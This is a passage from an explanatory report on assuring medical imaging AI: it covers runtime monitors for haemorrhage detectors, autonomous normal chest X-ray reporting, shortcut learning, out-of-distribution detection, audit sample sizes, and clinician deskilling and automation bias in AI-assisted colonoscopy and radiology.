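| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The monitor may be more valuable for negative outputs than for positive ones. At 5% prevalence, catching one missed bleed takes three or four unnecessary second looks, which many hospitals would probably accept. Catching a false detection mainly saves a radiologist from hurrying to a normal scan. A false alarm on a positive output is also worrying, because it flags a real bleed as doubtful.

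Among 8,935 of the hospital's scans in 2024, Fang and colleagues found haemorrhage in 6.5% of emergency scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans. The emergency figure matches the 6.5% in Chavoshi and colleagues' data. These figures contradict Carey, who describes 30% as the emergency setting, and Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, which says that the net gain for negative outputs occurs at a rate typical of emergency departments. By the researchers' own criterion, the benefit for negative outputs therefore applies to patients already in hospital, not to the emergency department, where a fast alert matters most.

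At 6.5%, the monitor would catch about five missed bleeds per 1,000 scans and prompt about 15 unnecessary second looks. The product would miss another 21 bleeds that the monitor would not catch. These estimates assume that bleeds in the emergency department are as hard to detect as those in the test set, which may not be true.

The gains are also a best case, because a radiologist who takes a second look at a very small bleed may still miss it. Radiologists read every scan anyway, so they would have found some of the bleeds the product missed without the monitor. The gains therefore show how much the monitor could improve the product's answers, not how much it could improve the radiologist's.

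### Building and maintaining the monitor

A monitor for another disease needs new networks and new labelled scans, but the amount of data is manageable. According to Carey, the journal version reports near-optimal performance with 4,592 training scans, a quarter of the full set. At 5% prevalence, smaller networks did well with only 918 scans. Large networks trained on the full set did worse at that prevalence, possibly because 41% of their training scans showed a bleed and the networks had adapted to that rate.

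Suitable data may be harder to get than it appears from the numbers. The licence for the RSNA scans allows only academic and non-commercial use, so a company could not simply sell a monitor trained on them. Fang and colleagues propose using language models to extract labels from existing radiology reports. Chavoshi and colleagues did this for their evaluation, and their model identified haemorrhage in reports with 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity. But a bleed that the radiologist missed is not in the report, so networks trained on these labels could learn to miss similar bleeds.

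Fang and colleagues expect to update the monitor as patients, scanners and imaging protocols change. A new version of the commercial product would require another test, because the thresholds depend on how often the product is right at each level of agreement.

Small hospitals are unlikely to have the staff for this. To address the problem, the monitor's developers wrote a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). They want policymakers to consider making monitoring a condition of deployment, with vendors responsible for enabling it. Since vendors are reluctant to reveal how their products work, the brief suggests that an independent body may have to oversee the monitoring. For radiology, it proposes the American College of Radiology, which is already developing an accreditation process for AI.

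Independence also matters for a technical reason: if a vendor trained the monitor on the same scans as its product, the two would be more likely to fail on the same cases. The brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups were underrepresented in the training data or differed from the patients in the test. A hospital would need to know whether the monitor performs worst on the same patients as the product.

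A cheaper alternative is to check the detector after radiologists have written their reports. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, used a language model to extract findings from reports in a study of 332,809 scans at 37 American radiology practices. They found that the odds of a false detection were about seven times as high on one manufacturer's scanners. A hospital can act on such a pattern only for later patients.

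Neither the Stanford study nor the policy brief published seven months later reports a test in which radiologists read scans with the monitor's result in view. Such a test would have to look closely at the green results. At 5% prevalence, about 1 in 110 negative outputs marked green would be a missed bleed, compared with about 1 in 45 of all the product's negative outputs. The green mark is therefore good evidence that a negative output is correct, but radiologists who see it on more than half of their scans may start to read those scans less carefully, as they may have done with the mammograms tagged "normal" in Germany. They could then miss bleeds that they would have found without the monitor.

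## Chest X-rays reported as normal without a radiologist

Unlike haemorrhage detectors and most breast screening software, some chest X-ray software reports some images without a human reading them. It scores each image for signs of anything abnormal and issues a final "normal" report if the score is below a very low threshold. Radiologists read all the other images as usual.

When the software clears a patient's X-ray, that threshold may be the only check before the report goes out. It is an output monitor, but not an independent one, because it relies on a score from the same network whose errors it is supposed to catch.

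### Where software may report alone

The best-known product is ChestLink, which the Lithuanian company Oxipit launched in 2022 with a claimed sensitivity of 99.9%. Sectra (2026), the Swedish imaging company that agreed in March to buy Oxipit, says ChestLink has a class IIb certificate under European device rules, so Sectra can sell it throughout the European Economic Area. Sectra is still seeking approval in other markets. According to Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights*, ChestLink can report up to 40% of normal films. In primary care, where up to 80% of films are normal, that would be at most about a third of all films.

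British radiologists have debated whether to let software report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. The NHS takes over 7 million chest X-rays a year, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that the country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Software that reported the normal X-rays within minutes would leave radiologists more time for the others.

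UK law currently prevents software from reporting chest X-rays as normal on its own. The NHS's *Complying with the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)* states that only trained human operators can be responsible for evaluating X-rays. Oxipit's *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025) suggests that this objection largely disappears if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and the hospital has a robust quality assurance process. But the radiologist would have to look at each X-ray for the sign-off to add much protection, and that would save little time.

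A legal report must also take account of why the patient had the X-ray. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the film is normal. Researchers disagree on what "normal" means. Some count harmless age-related changes as normal and others do not, which affects both how many films the software can clear and how many of its results count as errors. Under data protection law, patients may also have the right to refuse a decision made only by a machine.

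Liability for a missed cancer is also unclear. Instructions for existing products usually make the clinician responsible, which is hard to apply when no clinician has seen the film. A speaker quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting* expected courts to blame the user rather than the developer. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists other options, including sole liability for the manufacturer when software works alone, as the maker of IDx-DR has accepted for eye screening. The college considers autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced" and wants more autonomous software to require more evidence.

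In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. In September, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations, which include a staged rollout and continuous monitoring of new tools, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026) reports that public support depended on conditions including human oversight. The government will respond separately.

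Faster reports may not bring faster treatment. Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* describes a trial at five NHS hospitals in which software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue but did not report any as normal. Among 93,326 X-rays, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the researchers said the delays came after the report, in booking CT scans and clinic appointments. The trial does not rule out a benefit from having software report normal X-rays, since that would also free radiologists for other work.

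### Films cleared and disease missed

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies. The table uses the review's counts for eight of them. The last two columns express the same errors in two ways.

| Setting | Films | Share cleared | Abnormal films cleared | Abnormal per 1,000 cleared | Share of abnormal films missed |
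|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.8 | 3.8% |
| Screening, Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 18 | 7 | 2.8% |
| Hospital and GP patients, East Kent | 993 | 39.3% | 3 | 8 | 0.6% |
| Hospitals, Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 18 | 20 | 8.0% |
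| Hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 | 50 | 2.4% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 10 | 77 | 0.9% |

The Indian software missed a third of all abnormal films, yet only one in 1,000 of its "normal" reports was wrong, because just 0.3% of the films were abnormal. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of abnormal films, but one in 13 of its "normal" reports was wrong, because 72% of the films were abnormal. A hospital therefore needs both figures, and needs them for its own patients. (The review lists Denmark's cleared share as 28%, but that is the share of the normal films.)

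Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, although they rate the certainty of the evidence as low. They rely heavily on the Moscow study, which has the same lead author as their review. By their counts, the Moscow software raised no false alarms and 45% of the screening films were abnormal, whereas they put the usual share at between 1% and 20%. These results may be because the researchers counted every film the software passed on as abnormal, which would inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

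They also propose running two independent products on every film and clearing it only if both find it normal. They expect this to eliminate clinically significant errors and cut costs by 40.4%, compared with 43.7% for one product. The first claim is doubtful because two products can miss the same lesion, as the haemorrhage networks at Stanford often did.

"Abnormal" in these studies can include findings that need no treatment. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) counted the serious misses separately. The study ran a commercial product, Annalise, silently on 63,083 films at five NHS sites over 12 months. Annalise classed 12,422 films (about 20%) as normal. Radiologists' reports disagreed with roughly 750 of those results, though many of the disagreements arose because a language program had misread the reports. Experts who reviewed the discrepancies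 found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly lesions that were subtle or hidden behind other structures.

Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 of all 63,083 films. But the software could wrongly reassure only the patients whose films it called normal, and for them the rate is 31 in 12,422, or about 1 in 400. If the software had the same results across the whole NHS, at 7 million films a year, it would call about 1.4 million films normal, including about 3,400 with a significant finding that a radiologist would have reported.

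Radiologists also miss disease, and software often misses less. In the Danish study, the software detected 99.1% of abnormal films, compared with 72.3% for the original clinical reports. But a hospital can get this benefit by showing radiologists the software's findings, without clearing any films automatically. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* describes a planned rollout of tools that assist radiologists in this way.

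### Networks that learned the wrong sign

A network can score well on a test by relying on something that happened to accompany the disease in its training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The classic chest X-ray experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used networks built for research, so they show how this failure happens but not how often it occurs in today's products.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined films from two American hospital systems. About 34% of films from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. Ranking the films by hospital system alone would have given an AUROC of 0.86. Networks could learn to do this, because they identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of films. A pneumonia network trained on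 both systems had an AUROC of 0.93 on new films from those systems but 0.82 on films from a third.

The researchers then changed the mix of training X-rays to see whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered. When both training systems had the same rate, the network did about as well at the third system as at those two. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network's results improved at the two training systems but not at the third, because the apparent improvement came from recognising the hospital.

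COVID-19 detectors had a similar problem. Many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a network could separate the two groups by any difference between the collections instead of by signs of the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that networks with near-perfect AUROCs dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8 on X-rays from other sources. The networks had relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the letters marking the patient's left or right side. Maguolo and Nanni (2021) blacked out most of the lungs and found that a network could still identify which collection an X-ray came from.

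The shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung was the chest drain. Doctors put this tube through the chest wall to treat a large collapse, and it is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that about 80% of the collapsed lungs in a widely used public dataset already had a drain. A network trained on those films had an AUROC of 0.94 for collapses with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it was worse at finding the patients who still needed treatment.

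Later research found partial remedies. Rueckel and colleagues (2021) trained networks on films in which radiologists had outlined the collapsed area and any tubes, and the networks depended less on the drains. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that used signs of a patient's age, sex or race as shortcuts. The researchers could correct this at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but the correction often did not hold at new hospitals. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a manufacturer's claim to have removed a shortcut without testing the product on its own films.

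### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Developers make autonomous software safer by lowering the abnormality score below which it may report an X-ray as normal. This helps prevent it from clearing X-rays with faint or ambiguous disease, which tends to produce middling scores. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which lowering the threshold brought sensitivity above 99%, while specificity fell to between 28% and 67%.

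A shortcut can give a diseased film an extremely low score. Suppose the software clears films that score below 0.05, and an untreated collapsed lung scores 0.01 because the software relies on the chest drain used to treat the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.025 would send many more healthy films to radiologists but would still clear that patient. To catch the collapse, the hospital would have to lower the threshold to 0.01 or less, which would send radiologists so many healthy films that the software would save little work.

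The usual way of choosing a threshold can hide the problem. Suppose a developer requires 99% sensitivity on test films in which 80% of collapsed lungs have a drain. The software can pass by finding every collapse with a drain and 95% of those without:

0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 95% = 99%

In an emergency department where no patient has had a drain yet, the same software would miss 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 1%. A larger test would not reveal this if it had the same mix of films with and without drains. The developer has to report results separately for the two groups, which requires someone to have thought of drains as a possible shortcut.

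### Recognising unfamiliar films

An out-of-distribution detector gives every image a score for how familiar it is and rejects those below a cut-off. In an autonomous X-ray service, a rejected film would go to a radiologist whatever its disease score. Developers can set the cut-off by conformal prediction, as in COMPOSER, but the result depends on how they measure familiarity. There are three common ways:

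- **Confidence.** The detector takes the highest probability that the network assigns to any answer. If the disease score is 0.01, the network gives "normal" a probability of 0.99, so the film counts as familiar. A score of 0.5 makes it suspect. This costs almost nothing to compute but fails when the network is confidently wrong.
- **Distance in feature space.** The network's later layers reduce each film to a list of numbers, its features. The detector measures how far these are from the features of the training films, often after adjusting for how much each feature normally varies. It can reject a film with a confident score, but only if the features reflect what is unusual about it.
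- **Reconstruction error.** A second network learns to compress training films into a short code and rebuild them. It should rebuild an unfamiliar film badly, so the detector adds up the differences between the pixels. A small nodule covers few pixels and may hardly change the total, and some networks also rebuild unfamiliar images well.

All three can catch gross errors, such as a knee X-ray, though simple methods may be enough for that. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, compared two ways of separating retinal photographs from other images, including chest X-rays, brain scans and skin photographs. One used a deep network, and the other used a set of decision trees with 39 features chosen by the researchers, such as how round the bright area was and whether the corners were dark.

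The simple method and the network both had an AUROC of 1.000. On 15,234 images from test collections, the simple method was 99.9% accurate using images shrunk to an eighth of their original size. It took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, compared with about 180 for the network. It was also easier to explain, because an eye doctor would recognise its most influential features. But a photograph of a retina looks nothing like a chest X-ray, so this result is little evidence about spotting an unfamiliar disease in an otherwise ordinary film. Image quality needs a separate check. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes tools for this, tested with data from 39 centres.

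Unfamiliar diseases are much harder to detect. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, tested detectors on photographs of skin and microscope images of tissue. They trained networks on some diseases or tissue types, then mixed in others that were absent from the training data. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector accepted (lower is better) when its cut-off was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

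| Images | Confidence alone | Best automatic method on average | Same method with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 4 known types | 82% | 85% | 68% |
| Skin diseases, 40 known types | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Bowel tissue | 70% | 51% | 22% |
| Breast tissue | 89% | 78% | 77% |
| Average | 82% | 73% | 60% |

The last column is for CHILD, which sends at most 5% of images to a clinician to label. It estimates the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar scores from the images it has processed so far, and sends those just on the familiar side, where a wrong acceptance is most likely. It stores the features of each of these images with the clinician's label. For each new image, CHILD finds the closest stored match and moves the new image's score towards that match's group, "familiar" or "unfamiliar", without changing the diagnostic network. A very close match moves the score further.

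CHILD helped a great deal with bowel tissue but very little with breast tissue or the 40 skin diseases. Even with feedback, it accepted 60% of unfamiliar images on average. When Ye and colleagues chose the images for feedback at random and kept the rest of the method, it accepted an average of 62.5%, so the benefit came mainly from having confirmed answers to compare with, and much less from choosing which images to ask about. The test also simulated clinicians by using the datasets' labels as their answers, and real clinicians would make mistakes.

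No detector of this kind reliably protects against shortcuts. A film of an untreated collapsed lung, taken on the hospital's usual machine, may closely resemble thousands of training films. Its features could be close to theirs because the network learned to detect the chest drain rather than the collapsed lung.

### Re-reading a random sample

When radiologists read every film, their disagreements with the software reveal some of its errors. Films that the software clears automatically as normal no longer get this check, so Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of them. They don't expect reports of harm to be enough to find the errors.

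The size of the sample depends on what the hospital wants to show. Suppose a share *p* of cleared films hides disease. The chance that *n* randomly chosen films contain none is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is exactly 1 in 1,000. Solving 0.999^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000. So radiologists have to re-read about 3,000 cleared films and find no disease in any of them. If the hospital plans to tolerate a few misses, it needs a larger sample:

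| Misses allowed | Films to re-read |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The hospital has to choose a row before starting, because adding films until the results look good gives unsafe software extra chances to pass.

Safe software can also fail the audit. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, an audit of 3,000 films has only a 22% chance of finding no misses. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. The product in Storey and colleagues' trial would almost certainly fail, since its miss rate of 1 in 400 would produce seven or eight significant misses in 3,000 films.

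Re-reading 3,000 cleared films could use up all the time the software saves a single hospital. In that trial, the software would have cleared an average of about 2,500 films a year per site across the five sites, so one site would have to re-read every cleared film for more than 14 months to reach 3,000. Moscow's screening service, with over 315,000 cleared films, would need to re-read fewer than 1% of them.

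Re-reading a smaller sample would reveal a sudden decline in the software's accuracy too slowly to protect patients. If one of the British sites re-read a tenth of its cleared films, it would check 250 a year. If a software update then raised the miss rate from 1 to 10 per 1,000, radiologists would find two or three misses in the following year, while about 22 patients outside the sample would receive a wrong report.

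Pooling results across hospitals makes the audit practical. The Royal College of Radiologists has called for a single national monitoring system for medical AI, which could collect these results. However, the pooled rate can hide a shortcut that causes misses at only one hospital. If five hospitals are the same size and the software misses nothing at four but 4 in 1,000 at the other, the combined rate is 0.8 in 1,000, which is below the limit. Guaranteeing that each of the five meets the limit would take about 15,000 re-readings in total.

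The calculation also assumes that the second reader finds every abnormality. If radiologists detect 72.3%, as in the Danish clinical reports, they need to re-read about 4,100 films without finding a miss, instead of 3,000. They may do worse if they know that the software has already cleared a film. A hospital can avoid this by mixing the sample, unlabelled, into radiologists' ordinary worklists, which would also keep them in practice at recognising a normal chest. Some cancers are invisible on an X-ray, so the hospital would have to check for them in cleared patients' later CT scans and cancer diagnoses.

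## Colonoscopy: what happens to the doctor who is the fallback

Radiologists who no longer read normal chest X-rays may become worse at recognising them. Researchers looked for a similar loss of skill in colonoscopy, where some doctors use detection software on some days but not others.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while checking the lining for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor usually removes them during the examination.

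### How the software marks polyps

The software runs a neural network on the live video. The network scores regions of each frame by how closely they resemble polyps in its training data, and the software draws a box around any region that scores above a threshold. Some products also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it, and sends any removed tissue to a laboratory. If the box surrounds a bubble or a fold in the bowel wall, the doctor usually loses only a few seconds.

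The doctor is the fallback throughout the examination, and no runtime monitor signals when to take over. A screen without boxes looks the same whether the bowel is healthy or the network has missed a polyp. The network receives images of only the parts of the lining that the doctor brings into view, so a polyp behind a fold stays hidden unless the doctor looks there.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later bowel cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which software raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points.

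Most of the additional polyps are tiny. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that nobody has yet followed patients long enough to show that finding these polyps prevents cancer deaths. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless.

Some trials found no clear benefit. In German private practices, software did not significantly raise detection among 914 patients of experienced doctors, according to ReachMD. A trial at expert centres also found no significant increase in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, according to AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*. Detection did rise across American veterans' hospitals, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study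 finds*, which also reports a survey of 124 endoscopists there. Nearly 78% liked using the software, half thought it gave too many false alarms and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

### The Polish study

Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival, to give doctors time to get used to it.

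The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The table breaks this down by centre, with the later rates calculated from the published counts.

| Centre | Before the software | Afterwards, on days without it | Change in points |
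|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 |

Rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The rate among the five women dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

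Doctors showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 afterwards, and cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. These cases are too few to rule out a decline, but the measured drop in detection was in less advanced adenomas.

### Objections to the Polish result

Days with and without the software were chosen at random, but the headline figure came from comparing two periods, and other things had changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, against 62), which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period. However, the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37% of cases, so the researchers could not fully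 check whether the two groups had similar problems.

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel more quickly, and the study had no data on how long the inspections took. But the suspension also freed the time doctors had spent on screening, so their total workload may have risen less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

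Another reason for doubt is that doctors also found fewer adenomas on days with the software than before it arrived (in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4%), although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload, or a general loss of attention among the doctors, would lower the rate both with and without the software, and the study can't separate these explanations.

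If the software did make doctors less attentive, earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in many trials, the doctors who performed examinations with and without the software were regularly using it. In Poland, such a comparison would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points in adenoma detection (25.3% with the software against 22.4% without), even though doctors had found more adenomas before they had the software.

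In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the fall an early signal and lists seasonal variation among other possible explanations. Three months is also a short time for someone with 27 years of experience to forget how to recognize polyps. A drop in effort or concentration seems more likely than a loss of knowledge, and it might be easier to reverse.

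### Later studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. The Norwegian figures below are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish adenoma rates.

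| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With the software | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later, without the software | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but after adjustment they showed almost no lasting improvement. Their unadjusted detection rate in the later phase was 36.3%, but their patients in that phase were older. Experienced doctors did not gain from the software, and their detection rate did not clearly fall afterwards.

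This result is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it appears. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The measure also ignores polyps under 5 millimetres, which doctors might miss first if their attention lapsed. Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

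In Japan, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put software in half of one hospital's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, and the study had no group without access to the software for comparison. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the software. It also wrongly describes the fall in detection in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

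Trainees who learn with the software may never acquire the skill. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* cites an editorial that calls the software a possible crutch, which could hide a trainee's weaknesses until they have to work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite in Kraków, where doctors who had trained with software later performed better than those who had not. But they studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

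### Wrong suggestions and the people who check them

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can lead a doctor to act on a wrong mark or to overlook something the software did not mark. The second error is more dangerous in colonoscopy because a missed adenoma may stay in place for years, whereas a wrong mark wastes seconds.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

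| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right. These figures do not measure how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. A wrong rating is not always a missed cancer, because the scale has several steps.

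An experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, did include unaided reading. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. In the three sessions with supposed AI results, 12 of the results were wrong. On films wrongly labelled normal, the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to 33.0% with it. On films wrongly labelled abnormal, their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to 86.0%.

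Two changes in presentation reduced these errors. When the software also drew a box around the suspicious area, the miss rate fell from 33.0% to 20.7%. When the researchers told radiologists that the AI result would not be kept on file, false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5%, perhaps because nobody could later hold a disagreement against them. With either change, radiologists still made far more errors than with no AI result. The miss rates come from only four films, so their exact size is uncertain.

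In one study, explaining a model's predictions did little to protect clinicians from its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% unaided and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

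These experiments measured the effect of a wrong output on a particular case. Budzyń and colleagues cite two others that examined how people search. In one, doctors' eyes moved less over the colonoscopy screen when the software was on. In the other, readers of mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. A doctor who searches less may miss a polyp that the software also misses, without having followed a wrong suggestion.

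### A fallback that weakens

Runtime assurance depends on a fallback that works when needed. A doctor's performance as the fallback may get worse with regular use of the system, unlike the Boeing 747 control laws that back up the 777's flight software. The fallback's error rate in the abstention formula can therefore change after a hospital has measured it.

If the fall in detection in Poland was real and caused by the software, doctors working without it would find adenomas in 224 of every 1,000 patients instead of 284. This loss would occur whenever the software was unavailable, for example after a fault or a recall. Even if a monitor correctly switched off a failing network, patients would be left with doctors who were less attentive than before the clinic bought the software. The loss could also matter while the software was running, because only the doctor can catch polyps that it does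 not mark.

A hospital might not notice any of this. If the software makes up for the doctors' lower attention, the hospital's overall detection rate stays normal until the software is off.

Regular practice without the software, such as on alternating days, may not be enough to maintain doctors' detection rates. The Polish doctors were already doing about half of their diagnostic examinations unaided, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. A longer break might work better, if Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect wears off. In Norway, a break would have done little harm to the patients of experienced doctors, since the software did not help those doctors, but inexperienced doctors would have found fewer polyps.

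Another option is to ask doctors to commit to a judgement before they see the software's output. Psychologists call this and similar methods cognitive forcing. It suits still images, and German mammography software already withholds its safety-net alert until the radiologist has judged the examination normal. It is much harder with live video, because a polyp may be on the screen for only a moment. If the software delayed its box by a second or two, the camera may already have moved on. Inspecting each stretch of bowel twice, first without boxes and then with them, would avoid this but lengthen the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues recommend research on such methods, which their study did not test.

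A clinic can't safely rely on either remedy unless it also measures doctors' unaided skill, which takes many patients. A doctor who finds adenomas in 28 of 100 patients could have a true detection rate between about 19% and 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it. The four Polish centres combined had fewer than that in either period. One clinic working at the rate of those centres before the software arrived would take about a year to collect the second set.

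Clinics could instead test doctors on recorded examinations in which the polyps are already known. This would be quicker and put no patient at risk, but it would measure only whether doctors recognise a polyp on the screen, not whether they still look behind the folds. Doctors who know they are taking a test may also concentrate harder than usual.

### Who answers for the error

When a doctor follows a wrong output, American law has mostly treated the mistake as the doctor's. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Colonoscopy software also leaves the final decision to the doctor, who can see the bowel and decides what to remove.

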